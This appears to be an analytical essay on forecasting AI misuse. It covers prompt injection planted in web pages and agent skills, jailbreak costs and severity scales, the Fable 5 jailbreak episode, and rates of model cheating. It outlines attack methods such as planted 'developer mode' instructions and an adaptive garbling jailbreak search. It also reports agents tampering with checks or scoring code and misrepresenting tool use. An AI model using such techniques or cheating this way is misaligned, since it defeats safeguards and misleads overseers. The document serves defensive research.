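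Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) uses detections from Palo Alto Networks, the security company that Unit 42 is part of. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of these detections, and attempts to trigger unauthorised payments 6.2%. Both shares are far higher than the web-wide count would suggest, perhaps because a security company's systems are more likely to come across malicious sites. Unit 42 gives percentages without a total, and its text and chart give different shares for attempts to get past AI content moderation (9.5% and 5.5%).

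The most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The motive was plainly fraud, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack getting past a working ad checker. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the author was trying to do, so a personal website with instructions for visiting AI agents to delete their databases is "critical", even if no agent would obey.

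Two other security companies have reported smaller finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns that Zscaler documented: a payment scam disguised as software documentation and a fake cryptocurrency service. The attackers had raised the pages' search rankings so that agents would find them. The magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports ten planted instructions that Forcepoint found, with aims that included fraud and stealing API keys.

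Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint thinks that identical wording on several sites points to organised tooling, but copying would explain it equally well. In the larger count, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instructions, and Khodayari and colleagues saw no sign of coordination.

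### Add-ons for AI agents

Malicious instructions are much more common in "skills", packages of instructions that users install to teach an AI agent a new task. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for them. It found at least one critical security issue in 534 (13.4%), and human reviewers confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. Counts that rely on automatic scanning alone may therefore greatly overstate the number of malicious skills.

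*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes what it calls the first coordinated malware campaign of this kind, which the group OpenSourceMalware documented in February 2026. The campaign targeted users of Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw with more than 30 malicious skills, many of which relied on prompt injection that conventional code scanners often miss.

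It makes sense that attackers would prefer skills to web pages, because agents are meant to follow a skill's instructions but have to be tricked into obeying a web page. Email may be just as attractive, but outsiders can't scan private inboxes. A web crawl might also have missed the instructions that the Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020 planted for an AI vendor's testing system.

### Turning a scan into a sensor

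Web scans already meet some of the conditions that make EPSS possible. Common Crawl is public and appears monthly, so anyone can repeat a count. Planted instructions can also be grouped by template, which gives them a stable identity that jailbreaks lack. Khodayari and colleagues used software to replace details such as numbers, then put two instructions under the same template if their wording overlapped by more than 75%. Another team could apply the same rule and get much the same groups.

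The next step would be to publish monthly totals for each template, using the same method every time. So far, Google has repeated its scan without giving totals, and Khodayari and colleagues have given full totals for only one month. It would also be more useful to forecast whether a template will appear on a new host in the next 30 days than whether it will be on the web next month. The latter is easier to guess, because two-thirds of the archived pages had already contained an injection a year earlier.

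Scanners would also have to visit pages as an AI agent does, because a malicious site can show hidden instructions only to agents and a clean page to everyone else. Common Crawl would record the clean page. The phrase lists also miss instructions that are in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and these may include the most skilful attacks.

Even a perfect scan would find planted instructions without showing whether they had harmed anyone. An EPSS sensor records an attack that has reached somebody's network, but a page can carry a planted instruction for years without any agent reading it. A research group could narrow this gap by sending out decoy agents to browse with fake passwords and a fake wallet, then logging which pages contained instructions to steal these and which of those instructions worked.

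### Whether publicity predicts misuse

Published attack code is among the best predictors of exploitation in EPSS. A shared jailbreak saves attackers work in the same way, but the provider reads the same forums and can block it. Publicity might therefore be a sign of coming misuse, curiosity, or a flaw that is about to stop working.

There is some evidence for each. The hundreds of people who posted one jailbreak and never returned look like hobbyists. GPT-3.5's best-known jailbreaks became much less effective in November 2023, which suggests that developers tend to fix jailbreaks that become well known, although OpenAI had left some of the most effective ones working for months.

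*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider can keep up with new jailbreaks by retraining its detector. A detector trained on one month of jailbreaks and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the ten months of data, a detector missed 4% without retraining and 0.3% when retrained every week on its own judgments. Public jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to learn the new variants from the old ones.

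The evidence for misuse is mostly about techniques rather than particular prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work for many kinds of harmful request) against two of four leading models. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but don't say which techniques either group used or where it found them.

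Planted instructions are more direct evidence that old forum tricks reach people with bad motives. Unit 42 found that the people who write these instructions often borrow the invented "developer mode" and the rule-free persona that forum users were sharing in 2023. Such tricks seldom work by the time attackers adopt them.

Newer and better methods seem to spread slowly. In 2025, security researchers published several injection prompts for stealing data, but Google had found no significant use of them on the web by early 2026. None of the 57 case reports from Anthropic and OpenAI named a public jailbreak, though half of them did not describe a method.

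None of these studies traces a shared jailbreak from the forum to a later crime, and no published study appears to have done so. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test their detectors on a provider's traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this. Instead, they used votes from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded and rated jailbreaks, to make the more popular prompts appear more often in their data. This assumes that people use the jailbreaks they vote for, so the data can't be used to test that assumption.

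Jailbreaks that outsiders never see make the relationship even harder to estimate. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons through programmes that forbid participants to disclose what they find, and many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for a different reporting system, but the programme terms they quote are clear enough. The public record therefore omits jailbreaks that providers have bought, as well as those that private groups keep to themselves.

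An invented example shows how misleading that can be. Suppose 300 people a day try a famous jailbreak, 2% of them for a harmful purpose, and the provider blocks it after five days. That makes 30 harmful successes. Meanwhile, four fraudsters each use a private jailbreak twice a day for a month, unnoticed, which makes 240. The famous jailbreak would top any ranking based on publicity, with 9,000 attempts in the month if people keep trying it, but the private one leads to eight times as many harmful successes.

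A provider could measure how publicity relates to exploitation. For every technique that became public or that it learned of privately in a given month, it would count the harmful attempts and successes over the next 30 days. If publicity works as it does for software flaws, the public techniques should have more of both. If providers now block public jailbreaks quickly, the public techniques should have more attempts but not more successes, and a forecaster should treat a popular post mainly as a sign of what people want.

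## Controlled tests and whether severity ratings track ease or interest

Nobody has traced a jailbreak shared on a forum to a crime, but anyone with an account can test whether it works. Testers attack a model under fixed conditions, count the successes and publish a figure that others can check. Companies have begun to use such results to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Critics often object that these ratings measure how easy an attack is, while forecasters need to know whether attackers want to use it.

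### What it costs to break four models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the test that Barton-Cooper and Gleave summarised. The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Of these, 23 wrap a forbidden request, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical manual. The rest add elements such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question. Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

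The team then tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on only eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of the eight were tested on 24 requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

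| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is simply the money spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the spending turned up. Since a real attacker needs only one, Timm and colleagues also estimated what a single attacker would pay:

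cost ≈ price of one attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts spent on each attack

Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents and one attack in 50 is universal. The attacker tests each attack on 8 requests, and the 10% that look promising get a full test of 103, enough to be reasonably sure the attack is reliable. That averages 17.5 attempts per attack, so finding a universal jailbreak costs about $26, compared with about $155 if every attack got the full test. Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful attacks are minor variants of one idea, because one idea is harder to find by chance than several.

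The price therefore depends heavily on how the attacker works. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, an attacker pays $206 if they screen first and $954 if they don't. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the same domain, which is apparently the simple average. The models rank in the same order under every method.

The $14,000 figure is only a minimum cost, because after 1,000 failures in a row the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The same minimum applies to Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found nothing. This minimum depends on the size of the test, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

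Skill affects an attacker's chances more than money does. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-built attacks were universal jailbreaks, against 6% of the random ones, so an experienced attacker would probably need one or two tries. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes one such method, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attacker garbles a batch of harmful prompts until some get past the safeguards, then gradually removes the garbling while adjusting the attack to keep up the share that gets through. According to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. None of Timm and colleagues' 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for that model.

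The cost formula measures ease by design, so its result would not change if twice as many criminals wanted a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues present cost as a comparison between models, not as an absolute price. They also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help anyone. According to FAR.AI's announcement, nobody would pay these sums on a market. A real market price would tell a forecaster more because it would reflect demand.

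### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has more ingredients. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raters judge | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
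| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the recipe to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the recipe | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | Already public |

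The first two axes describe what the attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Raters add the four scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, raters stop scoring and assign CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is.

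A jailbreak's severity rating depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that had led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it, would have rated well above zero. A jailbreak with the same result today would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

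Raters may use their judgement to raise a level above the calculated one but never to lower it. Anthropic lists possible reasons for raising it, including a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others. The list is open-ended, so evidence of criminal use could presumably raise a level too. But if a jailbreak stayed on a public forum for a year and Anthropic found no criminal using it, raters could not lower its level for that reason. They could score the axes again if weaker models had caught up in the meantime.

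### Whether observed misuse counts

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of the four axes in the CJS draft.

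0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* bases 40% of the score on the share of vendors and models that a technique works on, 30% on the share of test topics it works on, and 30% on the quality of the output. The test topics, which include nerve agents and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, all count equally. 0DIN won't accept a technique that works only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it found that those models break the rules too readily anyway.

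| Scheme | What it takes into account | Is observed misuse an input? |
|---|---|---|
| CJS draft | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Not on any axis |
| Frontier Model Forum | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment | Not among these criteria |
| CNAS proposal | Breadth, whether it works in long tasks, danger of the output, number of people able to use it | No |
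| 0DIN's score | Vendors, models, subjects, output quality | No |
| CVSS version 4 | Ease of attack, impact, and optional threat information | Yes, in the optional part |
| SSVC | Exploitation and other circumstances of the organisation | Yes |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises immediate action on the most severe class of jailbreaks, and its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. A rating system that recognises misuse at that point does not help predict it in the weeks before.

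CVSS version 4, released in 2023, handles this better. Its Exploit Maturity metric records whether attackers have used a vulnerability, whether only demonstration code exists, or whether there are no reports of either. If nobody fills it in, the formula assumes attacks are happening. Evidence that attackers have ignored a vulnerability can therefore lower its score, which the CJS draft forbids. But somebody has to supply the information, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to neglect such adjustments for jailbreaks, as they did with CVSS.

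According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has replaced CVSS scores for software flaws with SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) in its instructions to US government agencies. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), a study of whether language models can sort vulnerabilities, explains that SSVC users must assess whether attackers are currently exploiting a flaw or there are credible reports of this. OWASP's draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities uses SSVC's decision trees, so it may be the best place to add evidence of misuse.

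Academic schemes can be even narrower. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores attacks on healthcare AI systems using four CVSS measures of how easy an attack is, then adds the harm of the attacker's final goal.

### The case against the ratings

The argument against severity ratings is that raters have to rely on what testers can measure before an attack, and testers mostly measure ease. Attackers choose their methods by profit, habit and the alternatives available to them, so the ratings can put flaws in the wrong order.

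Outside raters must rely on testers, but providers need not. Anthropic could have counted which techniques its banned users relied on. It instead chose four axes that outside researchers and rival companies can also score, which makes the rating more useful as a shared standard but leaves out the only direct evidence of what attackers use.

The criticism that testers measure ease applies more to the controlled tests than to the severity ratings. FAR.AI's dollar figures measure only ease. In the CJS draft, two axes concern ease and two concern what the attacker gains. 0DIN's score mostly measures reach and doesn't include the effort an attacker needs.

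The claim about how attackers choose has the best support. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue that most internet users come to no harm, despite weak defences, because someone who attacks at scale has to make a profit on average, and most possible attacks don't. An attacker might get into the occasional bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts are worth.

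The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak saves a malware writer ten hours a month, worth $20 an hour. Learning it takes two hours ($40), and there is a 30% chance of losing an account that costs $100 to replace (an expected $30). The writer gains $200 for $70, so the jailbreak looks worth using. But if an open-weight model on the writer's own computer would save nine of those ten hours with no risk of a ban, the jailbreak is worth only $20 more than the alternative and still costs $70. A sensible criminal would then ignore it, even though it is as easy to use as before.

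However, habit makes some old, ineffective techniques more popular than their ease or profitability would predict. For example, people who plant instructions on web pages still use the "developer mode" trick from 2023, though it seldom works.

### How well severity predicted attacks on software

Software has had severity ratings long enough for researchers to compare them with attacks. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared vulnerabilities that attackers had used with similar ones they had not. Medical researchers used the same method to link smoking to lung cancer, comparing patients with similar people who did not have the disease. Allodi and Massacci found that choosing what to fix by a high CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. Published demonstration code was a much better guide,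 and the presence of attack code on criminal markets was the best.

Resilient Cyber repeats the comparison with random choice, but CVSS does better in more recent data. In Empirical Security's figures for EPSS version 4, fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher did about one and a half times as well as chance, while choosing by EPSS did about twelve times as well. Severity ratings therefore carry some information about how likely a flaw is to be exploited, but far less than a model trained on attack records.

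CJS may not do as badly as CVSS, because its first criterion is what an attacker could already do without the vulnerability, which CVSS does not measure. Nobody outside the providers can repeat Allodi and Massacci's study for jailbreaks, since it requires a list of techniques that criminals have used. Anthropic could do it privately by comparing the CJS scores of techniques it has caught criminals using with those of similar techniques it has only seen in tests.

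The market result is the one most worth copying. A seller who advertises a working jailbreak on a criminal forum expects somebody to pay for it. But sellers lie, as the trade in supposedly uncensored models shows, so the useful evidence of demand would be repeat purchases or a price that doesn't fall over time.

### Three invented jailbreaks

Three hypothetical jailbreaks show how rankings by severity, ease and interest can differ. The first gets a model to find expert-level flaws in the control software of water treatment plants. It works on the first try and is posted on a public forum. The second gets a model to rewrite existing malware so that common security products don't detect it, and it circulates in a small private group. The third gets a model to write a simple program for stealing passwords, which several weaker models will also write.

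The scores below assume each axis runs from 0 to 4. Another rater could easily differ by a point or two, and the probabilities are guesses.

| | Water plants | Disguising malware | Password stealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 4 | 1 | Not scored |
| Total | 14 | 6 | CJS-0 |
| Chance that someone uses it for harm within 30 days | 3% | 95% | 90% |

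The water plant jailbreak ranks first by CJS but last by likelihood of exploitation. The study of banned accounts gives some support to the guesses about demand, since writing malware and disguising code were among the most common uses. Few people want to attack a water plant, and the state-backed groups that might often have their own tools.

But ranking by likelihood alone would be no better. The password stealer would rank well above the water plants, yet blocking it would achieve almost nothing because its users would quickly switch to a weaker model. A more useful ranking for a provider would use the harm that a fix would prevent, which is the likelihood of exploitation times the harm it would cause times the share of users with no good alternative.

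Suppose a successful use costs $20 million for the water plants and $300,000 for each of the others, and that the shares without a good alternative are 90%, 60% and 5%. The preventable harm is then $540,000 for the water plants, $171,000 for disguising malware and $13,500 for the password stealer, which matches the CJS order. But if the chance of an attack on a water plant were 0.5% instead of 3%, its figure would fall to $90,000 and disguising malware would come first. CJS can produce the right order without measuring attacker interest, but only if interest in the least wanted jailbreaks is not too low, and the scale can't show whether that is true.

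### Replies on behalf of the ratings

Defenders of CJS can argue that capability gain already captures much of the demand for a jailbreak, since attackers should want one more if it gives them something they can't get elsewhere. The Chinese AI company Zhipu, for example, tried Fable 5 before settling for models with weaker safeguards. The best evidence against this argument is that banned users mostly wanted help with methods that known malware already used. A scale that measures how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools will give low scores to the jailbreaks these users want most.

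The definition of capability gain is also a problem. Anthropic says it depends on whether a jailbreak helps experts or only novices. But a jailbreak that helps a hundred thousand novices a little may be used far more, and cause more total harm, than one that helps fifty experts a lot.

Another reply is that ease and use go together, because a cheaper attack pays off for more people. Software data supports this, since published attack code makes a vulnerability easier to exploit and was a good predictor of exploitation both for Allodi and Massacci and in EPSS. But ease probably works as a threshold rather than a steady influence. The criminal who demanded ransoms of $75,000 and more wouldn't care whether a jailbreak cost $58 or $278, but a cost of $14,000 might deter a small-time fraudster and would push almost anyone to try an easier model first. FAR.AI's results therefore separate the two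 weak models from the two strong ones well, but are of little use for predicting which weak model criminals will choose.

Ease also helps defenders, because providers tend to block prompts that circulate widely. A jailbreak with a high discoverability score may therefore work only briefly on a hosted model, which the draft has no way to reflect.

Severity was never meant to be a probability. That is a good defence of CVSS base scores, and NIST warns users about this. It is a weaker defence of CJS, because the draft says that severity depends mainly on the real-world risk a jailbreak creates, and two of the scale's axes concern likelihood, since they describe how soon harm could occur.

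Adding the axis scores together can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. A famous trick that gives attackers slight help with almost everything might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other three axes, a total of 13. A secret technique that gives expert-level help with several tasks, but requires skilled prompting, might score 4 for capability gain and 3, 1 and 0 on the other axes, a total of 8. If a hostile intelligence service has the secret technique, the ranking is backwards. Raters could correct this by raising the second jailbreak's level, but only if they knew about the intelligence service, and then they would already have evidence of attacker interest.

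Adding the scores makes more sense if each axis is logarithmic, so that one more point means several times more of what the axis measures. Adding logarithms multiplies the original quantities, so the total would represent something like gain × breadth × ease × availability. Anthropic describes only the levels as exponential, so this reading may be too generous to the draft. If it is right, the scale is a rough formula for expected harm that leaves out attacker interest, and a fifth axis for evidence of that interest could be added without changing the method. A first version could use attackers' documented requests to give one score to each kind of task a jailbreak unlocks. The score would have to be able to go below zero, or the floor rule would cancel half its value.

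The last reply is that a lack of past cases should not lower the rating of a flaw that could cause a catastrophe, because there would be none even shortly before the first one. No terrorist has killed thousands of people with the help of a jailbroken model, but it would be reckless to wait for one to do so before fixing a jailbreak that gives reliable help with nerve agents. If the harm would be $10 billion, even a 0.1% chance makes the expected harm $10 million.

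This reply is correct, but it justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It justifies putting severe harms first and using ease to decide which of several routes to the same harm to close first. It doesn't justify using ease as a substitute for likelihood with ordinary jailbreaks that help with malware and phishing, because those are common enough for providers to count. It also doesn't settle how much legitimate work a precaution should be allowed to block. Tightening a classifier always blocks some, and Anthropic accepted that trade-off deliberately with Fable 5, whose classifiers refuse many requests that are probably harmless.

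### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 the US government had to judge within a day how serious a jailbreak was, with no agreed scale and no estimate of likelihood. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The model shares its underlying system with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Officials therefore worried that a jailbreak of Fable would give the public Mythos's hacking abilities.

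Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to share a report on a jailbreak. At least five other companies also called. On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company, and did not explain the threat in any detail. That evening it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

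The sources who spoke to Axios said the jailbreak reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, but Anthropic called it narrow. According to CNAS, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

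Anthropic published its own findings on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight could write the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Claude model. Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic passes requests that the classifier stops to Claude Opus 4.8, which could also identify the vulnerabilities.

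If Anthropic's findings are right, the jailbreak's capability gain was about zero and it would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic has an interest in that rating, and it drafted the scale in the same weeks as it was arguing that the jailbreak was minor. The scale rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if weaker models can do the same thing, and that rule was bound to favour Anthropic's side of the dispute. The principle behind the rule is still sound, and Moussouris's reading of the report also supports Anthropic's side.

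But reproducing the results on Haiku did not fully answer the officials' concern. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. CyberScoop likewise reports that the administration feared what users might reach after a jailbreak. That fear was about how much more the technique could do than Amazon had already done with it. A rater who believed it could enable Mythos-level hacking would give it a high score on capability gain. CJS would have helped the two sides see that they disagreed about how far the technique could go, but it would not have settled the disagreement.

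Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions anyone using the technique for harm. A useful forecast would have covered only harm that would not have been possible with other models. A forecast of exploitation in general would not have helped much, because the chance that some criminal would use Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities was close to 100%, as it is for any capable model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending the models cost users and Anthropic $100 million, and that an attacker with Mythos-level help could do $5 billion more damage than one with GPT-5.5. Suspension would then be worthwhile if it removed at least a 2% chance of such an attack. Someone could have estimated that chance by multiplying three others: a 10% chance that the technique would extend to Mythos-level abilities, a 20% chance that a threat actor would get it before Anthropic had a fix, and a 50% chance that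 the actor would then use it successfully. The result is 1%, so the suspension would fall slightly short of being worthwhile.

No one could have defended those three numbers with confidence over a single weekend, but people could have looked for evidence on each of them at the time. Testers could have tried variations of the technique on harder tasks. The calls from other companies were evidence about whether outsiders would find it too, and CNAS reports that researchers at several of those companies had also jailbroken the model, which should have raised the 20% estimate. Anthropic could have searched its three days of Fable 5 traffic for similar prompts and checked what the accounts behind them had been doing.

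## Model misbehaviour that needs no attacker

In June 2026, officials had to guess whether a threat actor would get hold of the Fable 5 jailbreak and use it. When a model misbehaves without an attacker, there is no such person to guess about. The forecast depends on how often the model fails and how much people use it:

expected failures = failure rate × number of requests

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10 million requests, and its users make a billion requests a month. The provider should then expect about 100 failures a month. A person who makes 1,000 of those requests has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing one, and a small trial of the model would probably show none.

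| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically 100% |

The failure rate is an average over everything people ask. A rate of 1 in 10 million could mean that the model fails at only one kind of task, which makes up 1 request in 10,000, and fails at it once in 1,000 attempts. If a new product makes that task ten times as common, failures rise from 100 to 1,000 a month even though the model hasn't changed.

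The last column of the table also assumes that failures are independent. If copies of a model influence each other and failures come in batches of 1,000, an average of 100 a month means about one batch every ten months. The chance of any failure in a given month is then about 10%, but a month with any failures has at least 1,000.

### Tests of cheating

The simplest way to estimate a rate before release is to set a model tasks and count its failures. Gray Swan's tracker does this for cheating by AI agents on ordinary tasks, and by early December 2026 it covered 20 models. Besides the 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The company keeps the test tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also stops outsiders from judging how realistic the tasks are.

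These rates can't simply be multiplied by the number of real requests, because a test of cheating has to offer a chance to cheat and many real requests don't. At 0.8%, a billion requests would produce 8 million cases of cheating, but only 80,000 if one request in 100 offers a similar chance. The tracker doesn't estimate that share.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide differences between them. A model would score 8.0% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, it would cheat every time for a user whose work resembled those two scenarios.

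*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring code. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. These rates can't be compared with scores from a test that uses different tasks and models. Tests like these are better at showing which of two models cheats more than at showing how often either will cheat in use.

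### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid unrealistic tasks by using real conversations. Its researchers described an early version of the method in December 2025 and a fuller one in June 2026. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

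Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast rates for 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about using tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across several models was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

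However, many rates barely changed between models, so a forecaster could do well by assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, replay beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Replay was more useful where rates changed by at least half, coming closer in 8 of 11 such categories. Across the GPT-5 releases, it predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

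Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

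Replay can't measure the failure in the opening example. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

Outsiders can make less accurate forecasts from public chats. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI cautions that people who agreed to publish their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. Only the provider could check an outsider's forecast against real traffic.

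### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Replay has the new model answer each message once. A prompt that leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these small probabilities and used them to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of prompts, say 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
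2. Estimate, for each prompt, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A tester can ask the same question hundreds of times and count, or calculate the probability the model gives to one particular harmful answer, which is much cheaper.
3. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
4. Plot how rare each of these prompts is in the sample against its probability, using scales on which the points should form a straight line, and fit the line.
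5. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The scales come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If the Gumbel pattern holds, the share of prompts that reach a given score, written 1/n, follows

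log(1/n) = aψ + b

for high scores, where a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. The score of the worst prompt in n is therefore −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability.

In a hypothetical example, the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the size keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19.

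| Prompt | Chance of a harmful answer | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| Worst in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Sending each of the 1,000 test prompts once would give only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing a harmful answer. If users sent a million prompts of the same kind, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be over 70%. Most of that risk comes from the many prompts that each have a small probability of producing a harmful answer, not from the single worst prompt.

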